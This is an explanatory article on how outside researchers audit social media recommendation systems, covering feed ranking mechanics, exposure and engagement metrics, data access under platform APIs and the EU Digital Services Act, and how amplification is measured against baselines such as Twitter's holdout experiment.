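# Auditing Platform Recommendation Systems from Outside: Data Access Limits and What Public-Data Studies Can Establish

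## How is a feed made, and what can an outsider see of it?

A social media feed is a list of posts that software, called a recommender system, selects and orders separately for each user. On Facebook, it chooses among posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages (the public accounts of businesses, celebrities, news outlets and the like), and adds advertisements and posts from strangers. Two people who follow the same accounts can open the app at the same moment and see different posts at the top.

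Researchers, journalists and regulators want to know how this ranking affects the supply of news, politics and health advice, but few of them can inspect it directly. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) write in *Auditing Algorithms* that the algorithms change often and without notice, and that no record remains of what users saw. To address this, they recommend algorithm audits, in which a researcher queries a system repeatedly and draws conclusions from the results.

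Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later design, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names and compare the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar audits of internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines owned. Travel agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. An agent could see this from a terminal. A personalised feed is harder to audit because one strange recommendation to one user could have many causes, and only a systematic sample across many users or trials can reveal a pattern.

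### One post's way through a feed

Suppose a local television station puts a photograph of a flooded road on its page at eight in the morning. What happens next differs from platform to platform, but the large ones follow much the same steps, and two of them are fairly well documented. Meta publishes descriptions of Facebook's Feed. X has released part of the code behind its For You timeline, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the September 2025 version from the finished timeline back to its sources. (X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026.)

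The system first gathers candidate posts. When a user opens Facebook, the system collects posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out any that Meta has flagged as breaking its rules, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (last updated June 2026). A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, draws on public posts from accounts the user does not follow. X's software collects about 1,700 candidates for a timeline, and about 35 sources supply those from outside the user's network. The flood photo therefore becomes a candidate for followers who open the app while the post is recent, and perhaps for some people who don't follow the station. An outsider can see the photo, its time stamp and the station's follower count, but not which users it was a candidate for.

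Next comes prediction. A lightweight model cuts Facebook's pile to about 500 posts. Other models then estimate what this particular user would do with each one: comment on it, share it, linger over it, scroll past. Meta puts the number of prediction models at more than 100. X's default model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, and the software combines them into a single score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

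Each p is the probability that this user will take a particular action, such as liking or reposting the post, and each w is the weight that X gives that action. X then applies multipliers to the score. With the default settings in the released code, a reply from someone the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75 of its score, or about 56%. The released code does not include the real weights. All 30 weight settings default to zero, and X sets the actual values elsewhere. This stage leaves no public trace, so nobody outside the company can look up the score the flood photo got for any follower.

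Filtering happens at several points. Before scoring, X's software drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. After scoring, it can also remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Facebook removes rule-breaking posts at the start and ranks other doubtful material lower, which Meta calls demotion. An outsider may notice a removal because the post disappears, but a demotion leaves the photo on the station's page unchanged. Removal also means that researchers can no longer examine the post. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) lists a post with 32.5 million viewers, the fourth most widely viewed on Facebook's US Feed in the first quarter of 2026, but in place of the post it shows a notice that the post is no longer available.

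Finally, the system assembles the timeline. Facebook spreads out posts from the same page or group, inserts recommended posts and then adds advertisements. X mixes the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as account suggestions. The result appears on one person's screen. Afterwards, the public may see how often the photo appeared on screens, if the platform publishes that, and how many people liked, shared or commented on it. The public record therefore contains the post and these totals, but not how the system ranked the post.

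### What the tallies count

Exposure is what appeared on users' screens, and researchers count it in views, also called impressions. Reach is the number of different people who saw a post. In an example from the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Engagement is what people did with the post, such as reacting, commenting or sharing. These measures can rank the same posts quite differently. Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), published when the company began its quarterly reports, states that the content most people see is not necessarily the content with the most engagement.

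"View" sounds simple, yet a single company can define it in several ways:

- In the library of public posts that Meta opens to approved researchers, the whole post must be on screen for at least 250 milliseconds. A view of a reshared post adds one to both the reshare and the original. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* adds that the library gives no count for posts with fewer than 100 views, and that a count can be up to 17 days old.
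- In the quarterly report, content must cover at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, and the views of a reshare go to the original post alone.
- For the people who make posts, Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) defines views as plays for videos and as appearances on screen for photos and text. In the researchers' library, by contrast, a video on screen counts whether or not it played.

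A researcher who joins figures from two of these sources can manufacture a jump or a fall that no user experienced.

An account's follower count, the number of people who have chosen to receive its posts, is now a poor guide to the size of its audience on Facebook. In the second quarter of 2026, posts from public accounts that the viewer followed made up 14.8% of US Feed views. Posts from friends made up 20.2%, posts from groups 14.6%, and recommended posts from accounts to which the viewer had no connection 36.6%. (The rest came from smaller products such as events, and from logging discrepancies.) In 2021, Meta had put the share from friends and family at 57%. The company warns that changes in its methods make comparisons over time imperfect, but those changes are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

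A personalised feed orders posts by what the system predicts about the individual user. A chronological feed puts the newest first, and Facebook offers one, limited to accounts the user follows, under the heading "Following". Because of personalisation, people rarely see the same thing. Facebook's 20 most widely viewed posts in one quarter together made up about 0.03% of US Feed views, so a list of the top posts is very little help in working out what a typical feed contains. Researchers often use chronological order as the point of comparison, but it is not neutral. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, points out that it directs attention to people who post often and to people in nearby time zones.

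### Four things in one reaction count

Say the flood photo collects 80 reactions. Leaving strangers aside, and with invented numbers, the total might have come about like this:

100,000 followers × 40% who open the app in time × 10% of those who get the photo in their feed × 2% of those who react = 80

The following week the station posts another photo and gets 40. Perhaps it was a holiday and only 20% of followers opened the app. Perhaps the ranking put the photo in 5% of their feeds instead of 10%. Perhaps as many people saw it but half as many cared. Or the photo may have been duller, which would lower both its predicted score and the response of those who saw it. The count combines the effects of what the station posted, who was online, what the ranking showed and how viewers responded, so an outsider can't tell from the count alone which of them changed.

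If outsiders know that the first photo had 4,000 views, one per viewer, they can divide 80 by 4,000 and recover the 2%. They still cannot tell whether many people were online and the ranking showed the photo to a small share of them, or fewer people were online and it showed the photo to a larger share.

The 2% is also not a clean measure of how much followers liked the photo. Meta's ranking favors people who are predicted to respond, so the rate among those who saw the photo is probably higher than it would have been among all followers. Position in the feed matters too, since it is one of the inputs to Meta's prediction of whether a user will scroll past a post. Responses also affect later ranking. Meta lists the number of likes a post already has, and its ratio of clicks, likes and comments to views, among its ranking signals. Few responses in the first hour, because of a power cut in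 the station's town for instance, could therefore reduce the photo's exposure for the rest of the day.

Page-level time series track counts for a set of public accounts over weeks or years. Much of their appeal is that averaging over hundreds of posts reduces the effect of luck with any one post. But averaging can't separate the effects of things that change at the same time. An election changes what pages post, who is online and how people respond, and the platform may also adjust its ranking that same week.

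### Ways of looking in from outside

Reviewers have sorted the available methods in slightly different ways. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, went through 62 audits using a five-part scheme that builds on Sandvig and colleagues:

- code audits, in which researchers read the software;
- direct scrapes, in which they collect data through systematic queries;
- sock puppets, which are programs that impersonate users;
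- carrier puppets, which are impersonators whose actions affect real users;
- crowdsourcing, in which real people test the system.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) separates scraping from the use of an API, the official interface through which a platform provides data to outside programs. It also includes user surveys among its methods, whereas Bandy excluded studies of users' perceptions, reasoning that they investigate human behaviour rather than the machine's.

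*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits. It dropped the distinction between scraping and sock puppets, because researchers now use automated browsers for both, and instead recorded whether each study imitated a user with particular habits. That distinction seems better for feeds, because their output depends so heavily on the user.

None of these schemes has a separate category for page-level data or for randomised experiments on real users, though both deserve one in the study of feeds. Bandy would put page-level data under direct scrapes, and the Institute would put it under API audits.

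| Method | What researchers collect | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Page-level data | Posts, reactions and sometimes views for a set of public accounts | How did reactions to these pages change from month to month? |
| Scraping | Whatever a site displays to an automated visitor | What does the platform display for this search today? |
| Test accounts | Recommendations to accounts that researchers run | Does the feed change when the account's behaviour changes? |
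| Donated feeds | Copies or recordings of real users' feeds | What did these people have on their screens? |
| User experiments | Feeds, behaviour or survey answers of users whom researchers assign at random to different feeds | What difference does the change of feed make? |
| Published code | The parts of the software that a platform releases | Which mechanisms exist, and what inputs do they use? |

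Each method has its own weakness, and Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) describe several in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*. Researchers who use an API must trust or verify that its data match what the platform displays. A test account only imitates a person, and the imitation is likely to become less convincing after the first few interactions. People who donate their feeds are real users, but they may not resemble those who decline, and they differ from one another in so many ways that a researcher can seldom attribute a difference between two feeds to one trait. Published code can leave the effect of an input unclear. Bekavac and Mayer, for example, could establish that an author's paid verification badge enters X's ranking model, but not whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

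The evidence is also lopsided. Of Bandy's 62 audits, 25 dealt with search engines and only eight with recommendation algorithms. Urman and colleagues found that audits concentrate heavily on a few platforms, on the United States and on English. They explain that this matters because the pool of posts differs from country to country, so even the same algorithm will return different results.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

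In 2012 some YouTube uploaders attracted viewers by showing their cleavage in video thumbnails and marking the videos as "responses" to popular videos on topical subjects. Marking them this way presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend them next. Sandvig and colleagues use these "reply girls" to argue for systematic audits, and the case also helps distinguish three questions that people often confuse.

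What people saw is a descriptive question, and a good enough sample would answer it. One viewer's screenshot of a recommendation shows that YouTube made it once. To learn whether it was common, a researcher needs the recommendations that many viewers received, or at least view counts.

To find out what the ranking caused viewers to see, a researcher has to compare what they got with what they would have got under a stated alternative, such as the same recommender without the link between a video and its responses. The answer will depend on the alternative. Description alone is not enough, however large the sample, because some viewers might have come across such videos under any system, either by searching for them or because uploaders were producing so many. Howard and colleagues likewise find that observation yields mostly descriptive findings, while experiments, which change one thing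 and hold a comparison group steady, can yield causal ones.

Sandvig and colleagues suggest that a system that responds to an interest in politics by showing people cleavage might depress political participation, but they add that nobody had studied this. Finding out would mean comparing people who got these recommendations with similar people who did not. Such groups are hard to find outside an experiment, because a personalised system chooses what to show people partly based on what they have already done. A ranking could also greatly increase the number of people who see something without changing what any of them think or do.

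Public page data relate most directly to what people saw, but only where the platform publishes view counts. Reaction counts are less direct evidence because they record what some viewers did after seeing a post.

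## What data can outsiders get, and on what terms?

For most of the 2010s, researchers could get the counts on thousands of public posts from a platform's own API. Companies built these APIs mainly for commercial uses, such as automating a business's uploads to YouTube, and research was a side benefit. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the period from about 2010 as a golden age. Twitter's API was free and open to everyone, and verified academics could get a larger allowance. For some years, Facebook's Graph API let apps collect information about their users' friends as well as the users themselves.

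In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through one such app, a personality quiz that an academic had built. Facebook responded by closing off much of the Graph API. The communication scholar Deen Freelon concluded that researchers no longer had any systematic way to collect Facebook data without breaking the company's terms, and called the new period the "post-API age".

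CrowdTangle partly filled the gap. Facebook bought the monitoring tool in 2016 and later opened it to academics as well as publishers and journalists. Users could search public posts on Facebook and Instagram soon after they appeared, follow chosen pages, and download each post's time stamp and counts of reactions, comments and shares. CrowdTangle covered only the larger pages and groups and did not show how many people had seen a photo or a link. Still, it suited page-level time series well, and much of the research on Facebook pages relies on it. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

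Facebook also shared data through partnerships with academics. One of these, Social Science One, delivered less useful data than it had promised, and production errors, discovered later, had left out half of the dataset. For the 2020 US election, Meta worked with a group of outside academics on studies of its users, but by 2025 it had not repeated the collaboration. Mimizuka and colleagues borrow the phrase "independence by permission" to describe how even researchers who take no money from a company depend on its consent.

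Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and later renamed X, ended free access to its data in 2023, including its academic programme. Its paid API then cost from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month ($60,000 a year) for a million posts a month. Reddit imposed similar restrictions. Part of the reason was the rise of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, because platforms grew warier of giving their text away.

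### What replaced the open interfaces

The Meta Content Library, the source of the view counts described earlier, is Meta's successor to CrowdTangle. It improves on CrowdTangle by showing exposure as well as engagement, but its access conditions are tighter. Meta admits only researchers at universities and nonprofit institutions, which shuts out most of the newsrooms that used CrowdTangle. Each project needs its own application, and the university has to sign a legal agreement with Meta. The head of a large American lab told Mimizuka and colleagues that this probably took several weeks, or maybe a few months.

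Researchers who use the library's API do their analysis in a secure virtual environment, which they enter through a VPN and repeated identity checks. They can download only posts from accounts above a follower threshold. Meta allows 1,000 queries every seven days, and researchers can retrieve up to 100,000 records at a time. A team that used one query per page could therefore update its data on at most 1,000 pages a week.

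TikTok's Research API lets researchers download data to their own computers. Between October 2024 and February 2025, when Mimizuka and colleagues held their interviews, TikTok accepted only university researchers. It had turned away a European civil-society group and a publicly funded research institute for that reason. In theory users could download 100,000 videos a day, but one interviewee said he had never come close to that limit, and several described frequent server errors.

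The data could also be wrong. A media researcher asked the TikTok API for every video a politician had posted in September and got 10, but the politician's profile showed 12. The researcher ran the same query again and got nine. In a page-level time series, errors like these would look like changes in how often the politician posted.

Some researchers buy or scrape data. One interviewee bought TikTok data from a vendor and used it to check the API. Commercial analytics firms sell dashboards and datasets to anyone who can pay, with no application, but buyers may not be able to find out how the firm chose its accounts or what it missed. Scraping needs no permission in advance and takes only programmers' time, but platforms try to block it and their terms usually forbid it.

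| Route | Who may use it | Price | Where the analysis runs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Content Library | Approved researchers at universities and nonprofits | No fee to Meta | Secure virtual environment | 1,000 queries per seven days |
| TikTok Research API | Approved university researchers (early 2025) | Free | Researchers' own computers | 100,000 videos a day in theory |
| X's paid API | Paying customers | $100 to $5,000 a month (early 2025) | Researchers' own computers | 10,000 to a million posts a month |
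| Commercial analytics firms | Paying customers | By contract | The firm's dashboard or purchased files | Whatever the firm collects |
| Scraping | Anyone with the skills | Staff time | Researchers' own computers | Blocking, and legal risk |

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires some of the data access that platforms otherwise grant at their discretion. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines". *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) notes that designation is based on size and does not imply wrongdoing.

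According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission last updated the list in August 2026, when it added Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox and designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so the duties apply to these three from December 2026. Researchers have reason to welcome the change at Reddit. Two of the people whom Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed had applied for access to its API. One never got an answer, and the other learned from a Reddit employee at a workshop that the company had already made its decisions.

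Article 40 of the DSA sets out two routes to data. One, Article 40(12), covers public data, meaning what anyone can see on the platform. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* gives the number of likes, comments or reposts on a post as examples. Platforms must provide this data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or minors.

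Under this route the platform screens the applicants, and the results have varied greatly. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers. Of the 31 who had applied to X, nine had succeeded and nine had failed. TikTok had accepted none of its 21 applicants and refused 10, while Meta had accepted six of 19 applicants to its Content Library and refused one. Most of the others were still waiting. The respondents were volunteers from professional associations and research networks, so these figures don't give a reliable approval rate for all applicants.

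The route for non-public data, Article 40(4), takes the decision away from the platform. The Commission filled in the details in a delegated act, a set of secondary rules, and an online portal for applications opened on 28 October 2025. A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through the portal, either to the Digital Services Coordinator (the national regulator for the DSA) at home or to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base.
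2. A home coordinator that receives an application adds an initial assessment and passes it on.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country decides, as the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains. For 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), that was Coimisiún na Meán itself, the Irish media regulator.
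4. If the coordinator approves, it grants the applicant the status of "vetted researcher" and sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
5. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that handing them over would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets.

The conditions are demanding. Bruns (2026) lists them in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Applicants must belong to a research institution, though not necessarily one in the EU. They need a data management plan, a privacy assessment and security that meets international standards. They must show that they cannot get the data any other way, and they must apply separately for every platform. They must also study systemic risk, so someone who wanted to know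 whether a ranking change had reduced the audience of local news pages would probably have to present this as a risk to something like elections.

A vetted researcher might see data that isn't public. Weller's examples include user profiles, the flagging of problematic content and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries a change on some of its users. Records of which posts the ranking demoted, and for whom, seem to qualify too. But applicants have to guess what records a company keeps. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, though Weller considers these superficial so far.

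### Enforcement on public data

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The fine covered X's advertising archive and paid verification badges as well as its restrictions on researchers' access to data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission found several of these restrictions unlawful. Charging for access, particularly without offering an alternative, unlawfully restricts researchers' use of public data. A platform may not reject applicants only because they have no institutional affiliation. X had also claimed, on data protection grounds, that applicants must live in the EU, but Article 40(12) does not require this if their research concerns risks there.

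X then submitted a plan, which the Commission approved on 16 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists free access to public data for eligible researchers, faster screening, and an end to the contractual ban on those researchers scraping public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then undergo an outside audit. The Board for Digital Services, made up of the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission approved it anyway, with some clarifications.

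Musk is asking the courts to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that both companies appeared to be denying researchers adequate access to public data. According to SCL's summary, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the companies' procedures and tools may be so burdensome that researchers often end up with partial or unreliable data. This matches what the interviewees had described some months earlier. The companies can still contest the preliminary findings or settle by offering binding commitments. If the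 Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Meta has since settled a different part of its case. *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (European Commission, 30 November 2026) describes commitments that make it easier for users to report posts and challenge removals but do nothing for researchers. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the matters still under investigation include Meta's lack of an effective tool for outsiders to follow public debate and elections in real time. The Commission had raised this in 2024, when Meta was preparing to close CrowdTangle without what the Commission considered an adequate replacement. More than two years after the closure, the Commission says Meta has not offered sufficiently solid commitments on the point.

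The more recent news about TikTok concerns its For You feed rather than data access. In November 2026, the EU told the company to change the feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

Access to TikTok data may have become easier. In another set of conference notes, Bruns writes that figures from the platforms and from a tracker to which researchers report their own results suggest that TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while X rejected about three quarters. In the earlier survey, no TikTok applicant had yet succeeded. The difference may reflect a change of policy, or just decisions that were pending when the researchers answered. Approval does not guarantee that the API returns complete data.

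### The first requests for non-public data

The coordinators had received 49 applications for vetted access by 19 May 2026, most of them for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports that they had approved none by mid-September.

In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes the rejection of its application for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of this procedure. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the period that the delegated act specifies. It found that the application failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, it found that the team had not proved its status, had not said enough about its independence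 from commercial interests and had not sufficiently shown that it could keep the data secure.

These are shortcomings in the paperwork, and a second attempt might fix them. The procedure is also new, and regulators have reason to be careful with the first approvals, since any leak would discredit it. Even so, the timetable looks slow. Eighty working days from 19 May ended in early September, so if the countdown had started for all 49 applications, they would all have had an answer by the time of Weller's talk. For many it probably had not started, because coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider an application for approval. A researcher who hopes to study an election would need to apply long before the campaign.

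### Privacy, security and cost

Platforms opposed much of this. They argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them negligently, and they wanted researchers to be accountable for any misuse. The Cambridge Analytica affair gives this argument some weight, since the data passed through an academic's hands. Platforms also have commercial reasons to object, since they can sell posts and have little incentive to pay for research that may embarrass them.

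Researchers reply that the same companies sell data to paying customers, which makes the concern about sensitivity harder to believe. They also object to requirements that aren't adjusted to the kind of data requested. A researcher at a European civil-society organisation told Mimizuka and colleagues that LinkedIn's application had around 40 questions, and that its security and privacy demands were "absolutely disproportionate" for public data. Another, who had used Meta's library, thought its designers had put so much effort into preventing leaks that the tool was barely usable.

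The privacy argument is much stronger for some data than for others. The number of likes on a broadcaster's post reveals almost nothing about any individual. A log of which users lingered over which posts could reveal their politics, health or sexuality, and removing their names might not protect them. Strict conditions therefore make sense for access under Article 40(4). They are harder to justify for page-level counts that platforms already display publicly. However, a large collection of posts by private individuals raises privacy questions even when each post is public.

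Other complaints were that the access terms don't fit the way research is done. Applying for a single project doesn't suit a lab with many changing questions, and at one American lab only one project at a time could use an API because all the members shared a quota. Several Europeans pointed out that Meta had at first required approval from an ethics board, which many social science departments in Europe don't have. Meta later dropped the requirement. People in small countries found that the follower thresholds excluded pages that count as large there. Interviews with 19 people can't show how common each problem is, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. But 12 of the interviewees worked in the EU, where the law supports researchers' access to data, and a user can check several of the problems, such as the missing TikTok videos.

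The meaning of "data" is itself in dispute. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) reports that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and that platforms interpret it narrowly, as aggregated and anonymised datasets whose contents they have fixed beforehand. Under that interpretation, a researcher could get average figures for a feed but not an example of an actual feed.

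*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explains how the DSA fits with the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data. The guidelines, dated September 2026, come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. They have a chapter on recommender systems but none on Article 40. The EDPB thinks that showing a person particular content could in some cases count as an automated "decision" about that person, notably where the consequences are serious. It also wants platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has chosen a feed that does not rely on it. Neither position establishes what a platform may give a researcher.

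### Britain and the United States

Britain is still deciding what kind of access to give researchers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government powers to set up a framework for research into online safety, but researchers cannot yet use it to demand data. In September 2026 an expert taskforce recommended three routes, summarised in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). The taskforce wants clearer legal guidance for scraping in the public interest and common standards for data donation, in which users pass on their own data. Its largest proposal is an independent body, established by law, that would accredit researchers and manage secure access to platform data.

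*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the report's lead author, explains the reasoning. Scraping collects only public material, and data donation collects only what individual users can hand over, so researchers need an intermediary to get data that a platform holds internally. Setting up that body will take time because the government has yet to settle its funding, governance and technical design. Guidance on scraping could come much sooner, and a statutory "safe harbor" for researchers might follow. The taskforce also wants platforms to keep offering APIs, particularly for real-time research.

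In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give researchers a right of access. Without such a law, those whom a platform turns away often scrape, and the courts have drawn the limits case by case:

- In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping profiles that anyone can view probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law. Later that year a lower court nevertheless found that hiQ, an analytics company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.
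- In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled for a company that sells scraped data. Meta's terms, as the judge read them, did not prohibit the scraping of public pages by a visitor who had not logged in.
- In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), another Californian judge dismissed X's suit against a campaign group that had scraped the platform for reports on hate speech. The judge concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism.

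Together, these rulings offer the most protection to people who collect public pages without an account, but none of them gives researchers a general right to scrape. Users normally have to log in and accept the platform's terms to see a personalised feed, so researchers who record what people see there run a greater legal risk than those who count reactions on public posts.

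## Amplified compared with what?

However researchers obtain their data, they can measure what the ranking did for a post only against a baseline, the exposure that the post would have had under some alternative. Amplification expresses the difference as a percentage:

amplification = (exposure under the ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline − 1) × 100%

At zero the ranking makes no difference, at 100% it doubles exposure, and a negative figure means that it suppresses the post.

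A claim that a platform's ranking amplifies content is incomplete unless it names the baseline. Suppose a political party's posts make up 12% of a ranked feed, but would make up 8% of a chronological feed and 15% of a feed based on what users say they want. The ranking amplifies the party by 50% relative to the chronological feed (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5) and suppresses it by 20% relative to users' stated wishes (12 ÷ 15 = 0.8). The party's opponents could correctly quote the first figure, and its supporters the second.

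Measuring amplification also requires a unit. The figures above are shares of a feed. Suppose the ranking also keeps people scrolling, so that a typical user sees 150 posts a day instead of 100. The party's daily views per user then rise from 8 to 18, so amplification measured in views is 125%. Much of that increase comes from the extra scrolling, which would raise the views of most other posts too.

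### Six baselines

The table extends the example with more invented figures. The party's 12% share of the ranked feed stays the same throughout.

| Baseline | Comparison figure | Amplification | What it holds fixed | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 8% of the feed | +50% | The user, the moment and the accounts followed | Past effects of ranking on whom people follow and what they post |
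| Posts from followed accounts | 10% of everything those accounts posted that day | +20% | The accounts the user chose | The role of posts from strangers, which have no baseline |
| An earlier period | 6% of the ranked feed six months ago | +100% | The platform and the party | Elections, new users, a change in what the party posts |
| Other kinds of content | A rival party that the ranking amplifies by 80% over the chronological feed | −17% relative to the rival | The platform and the period | Differences between the parties' posts and audiences |
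| Another platform | 16% of the ranked feed there | −25% | The topic, and the dates if researchers match them | Different users, and the other platform's own ranking |
| What users say they want | 15% of the feed | −20% | The user and the pool of posts | The gap between what people say they want and what they would actually read |

The chronological feed is the usual baseline, and it is also the control in experiments such as the one that Northwestern University (2026) describes. But it does not show what people would see if the platform had never ranked anything. People follow accounts that the ranking once showed them, and authors learn to write posts that it ranks highly. Both feeds contain these effects, so comparing them cancels the effects out. Chronological order also favours frequent posters, so a party that posts 40 times a day can look suppressed under any ranking that limits repetition.

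A chronological feed depends on when the user opens the app, and using everything that followed accounts posted as the baseline avoids this problem. However, that baseline is zero for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so their amplification ratio can't be calculated. This is a serious gap on Facebook, where recommendations from unconnected accounts make up more than a third of US Feed views.

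Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, compared volunteers' timelines with recent posts from the accounts they followed. Tweets with no likes had an amplification of −88%. However, the researchers counted likes weeks after the tweets were posted, and a tweet that the ranking shows to few people has little chance of getting any. The lack of likes is therefore probably partly a result of low amplification rather than its cause.

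Outsiders who use page-level data usually have only an earlier period as a baseline, so the amplification ratio also reflects everything else that changed between the two periods.

### Twitter's holdout experiment

Twitter was in a much better position because, when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological timeline, and it kept adding newly created accounts to this group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with another random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

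They counted a person as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of tweets, such as all those by one party's legislators, they then calculated each day:

amplification = ((ranked-group users reached + 1) ÷ (4 × control users reached + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large as the control group, and the added constants prevent division by zero. If a party reached 8,000 people in the ranked group and 1,000 in the control group, the result would be 8,001 ÷ 4,004 − 1, or about 100%. Each person counts once a day, however many of the party's tweets they see. If ranking led more people to see one tweet and fewer people to see ten, it could therefore count as amplification even if total views fell.

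The political analysis covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. The ranking amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gaps were widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones, and neither governing nor opposition parties were consistently amplified more.

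However, when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. Some politicians had amplification as high as 400%, and others were below zero. The individual and group results can differ because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two politicians might each reach a different 100 people in chronological feeds and 200 people in ranked ones, which gives each an amplification of 100%. If the ranking shows both to the same 200 people, their combined audience is still 200 and the pair's amplification is zero. If it shows them to separate groups, they reach 400 people and the pair's amplification is 100%. The claim that Twitter amplified the right therefore holds for parties' combined audiences, but the typical right-wing politician had no detectable advantage.

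Measured amplification also depends on how outlets are labeled. Huszár and colleagues also examined tweets that linked to American news articles, using ratings of the outlets' political leaning from two companies, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, amplification was notably low for the partisan left, at 10.5%, and differed little among most of the other categories. The companies disagreed mainly about left-leaning outlets, which Ad Fontes tended to rate as more neutral.

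Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than almost anything outsiders can produce, but it does not isolate the control group completely. Its members followed people who had ranked timelines and saw what those people chose to share, so treating one group also changed outcomes in the other, a problem called interference. The researchers expected this to make the groups more alike, so that their figures would understate the true effect. The control group also still received personalised search results, trends and suggestions of accounts to follow. Its timeline held only tweets and retweets from followed accounts, whereas the ranked timeline could add tweets that those accounts had liked. The experiment therefore compares two whole products, and some of the amplification may come from the larger supply of posts rather than from their order.

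### What users said they wanted

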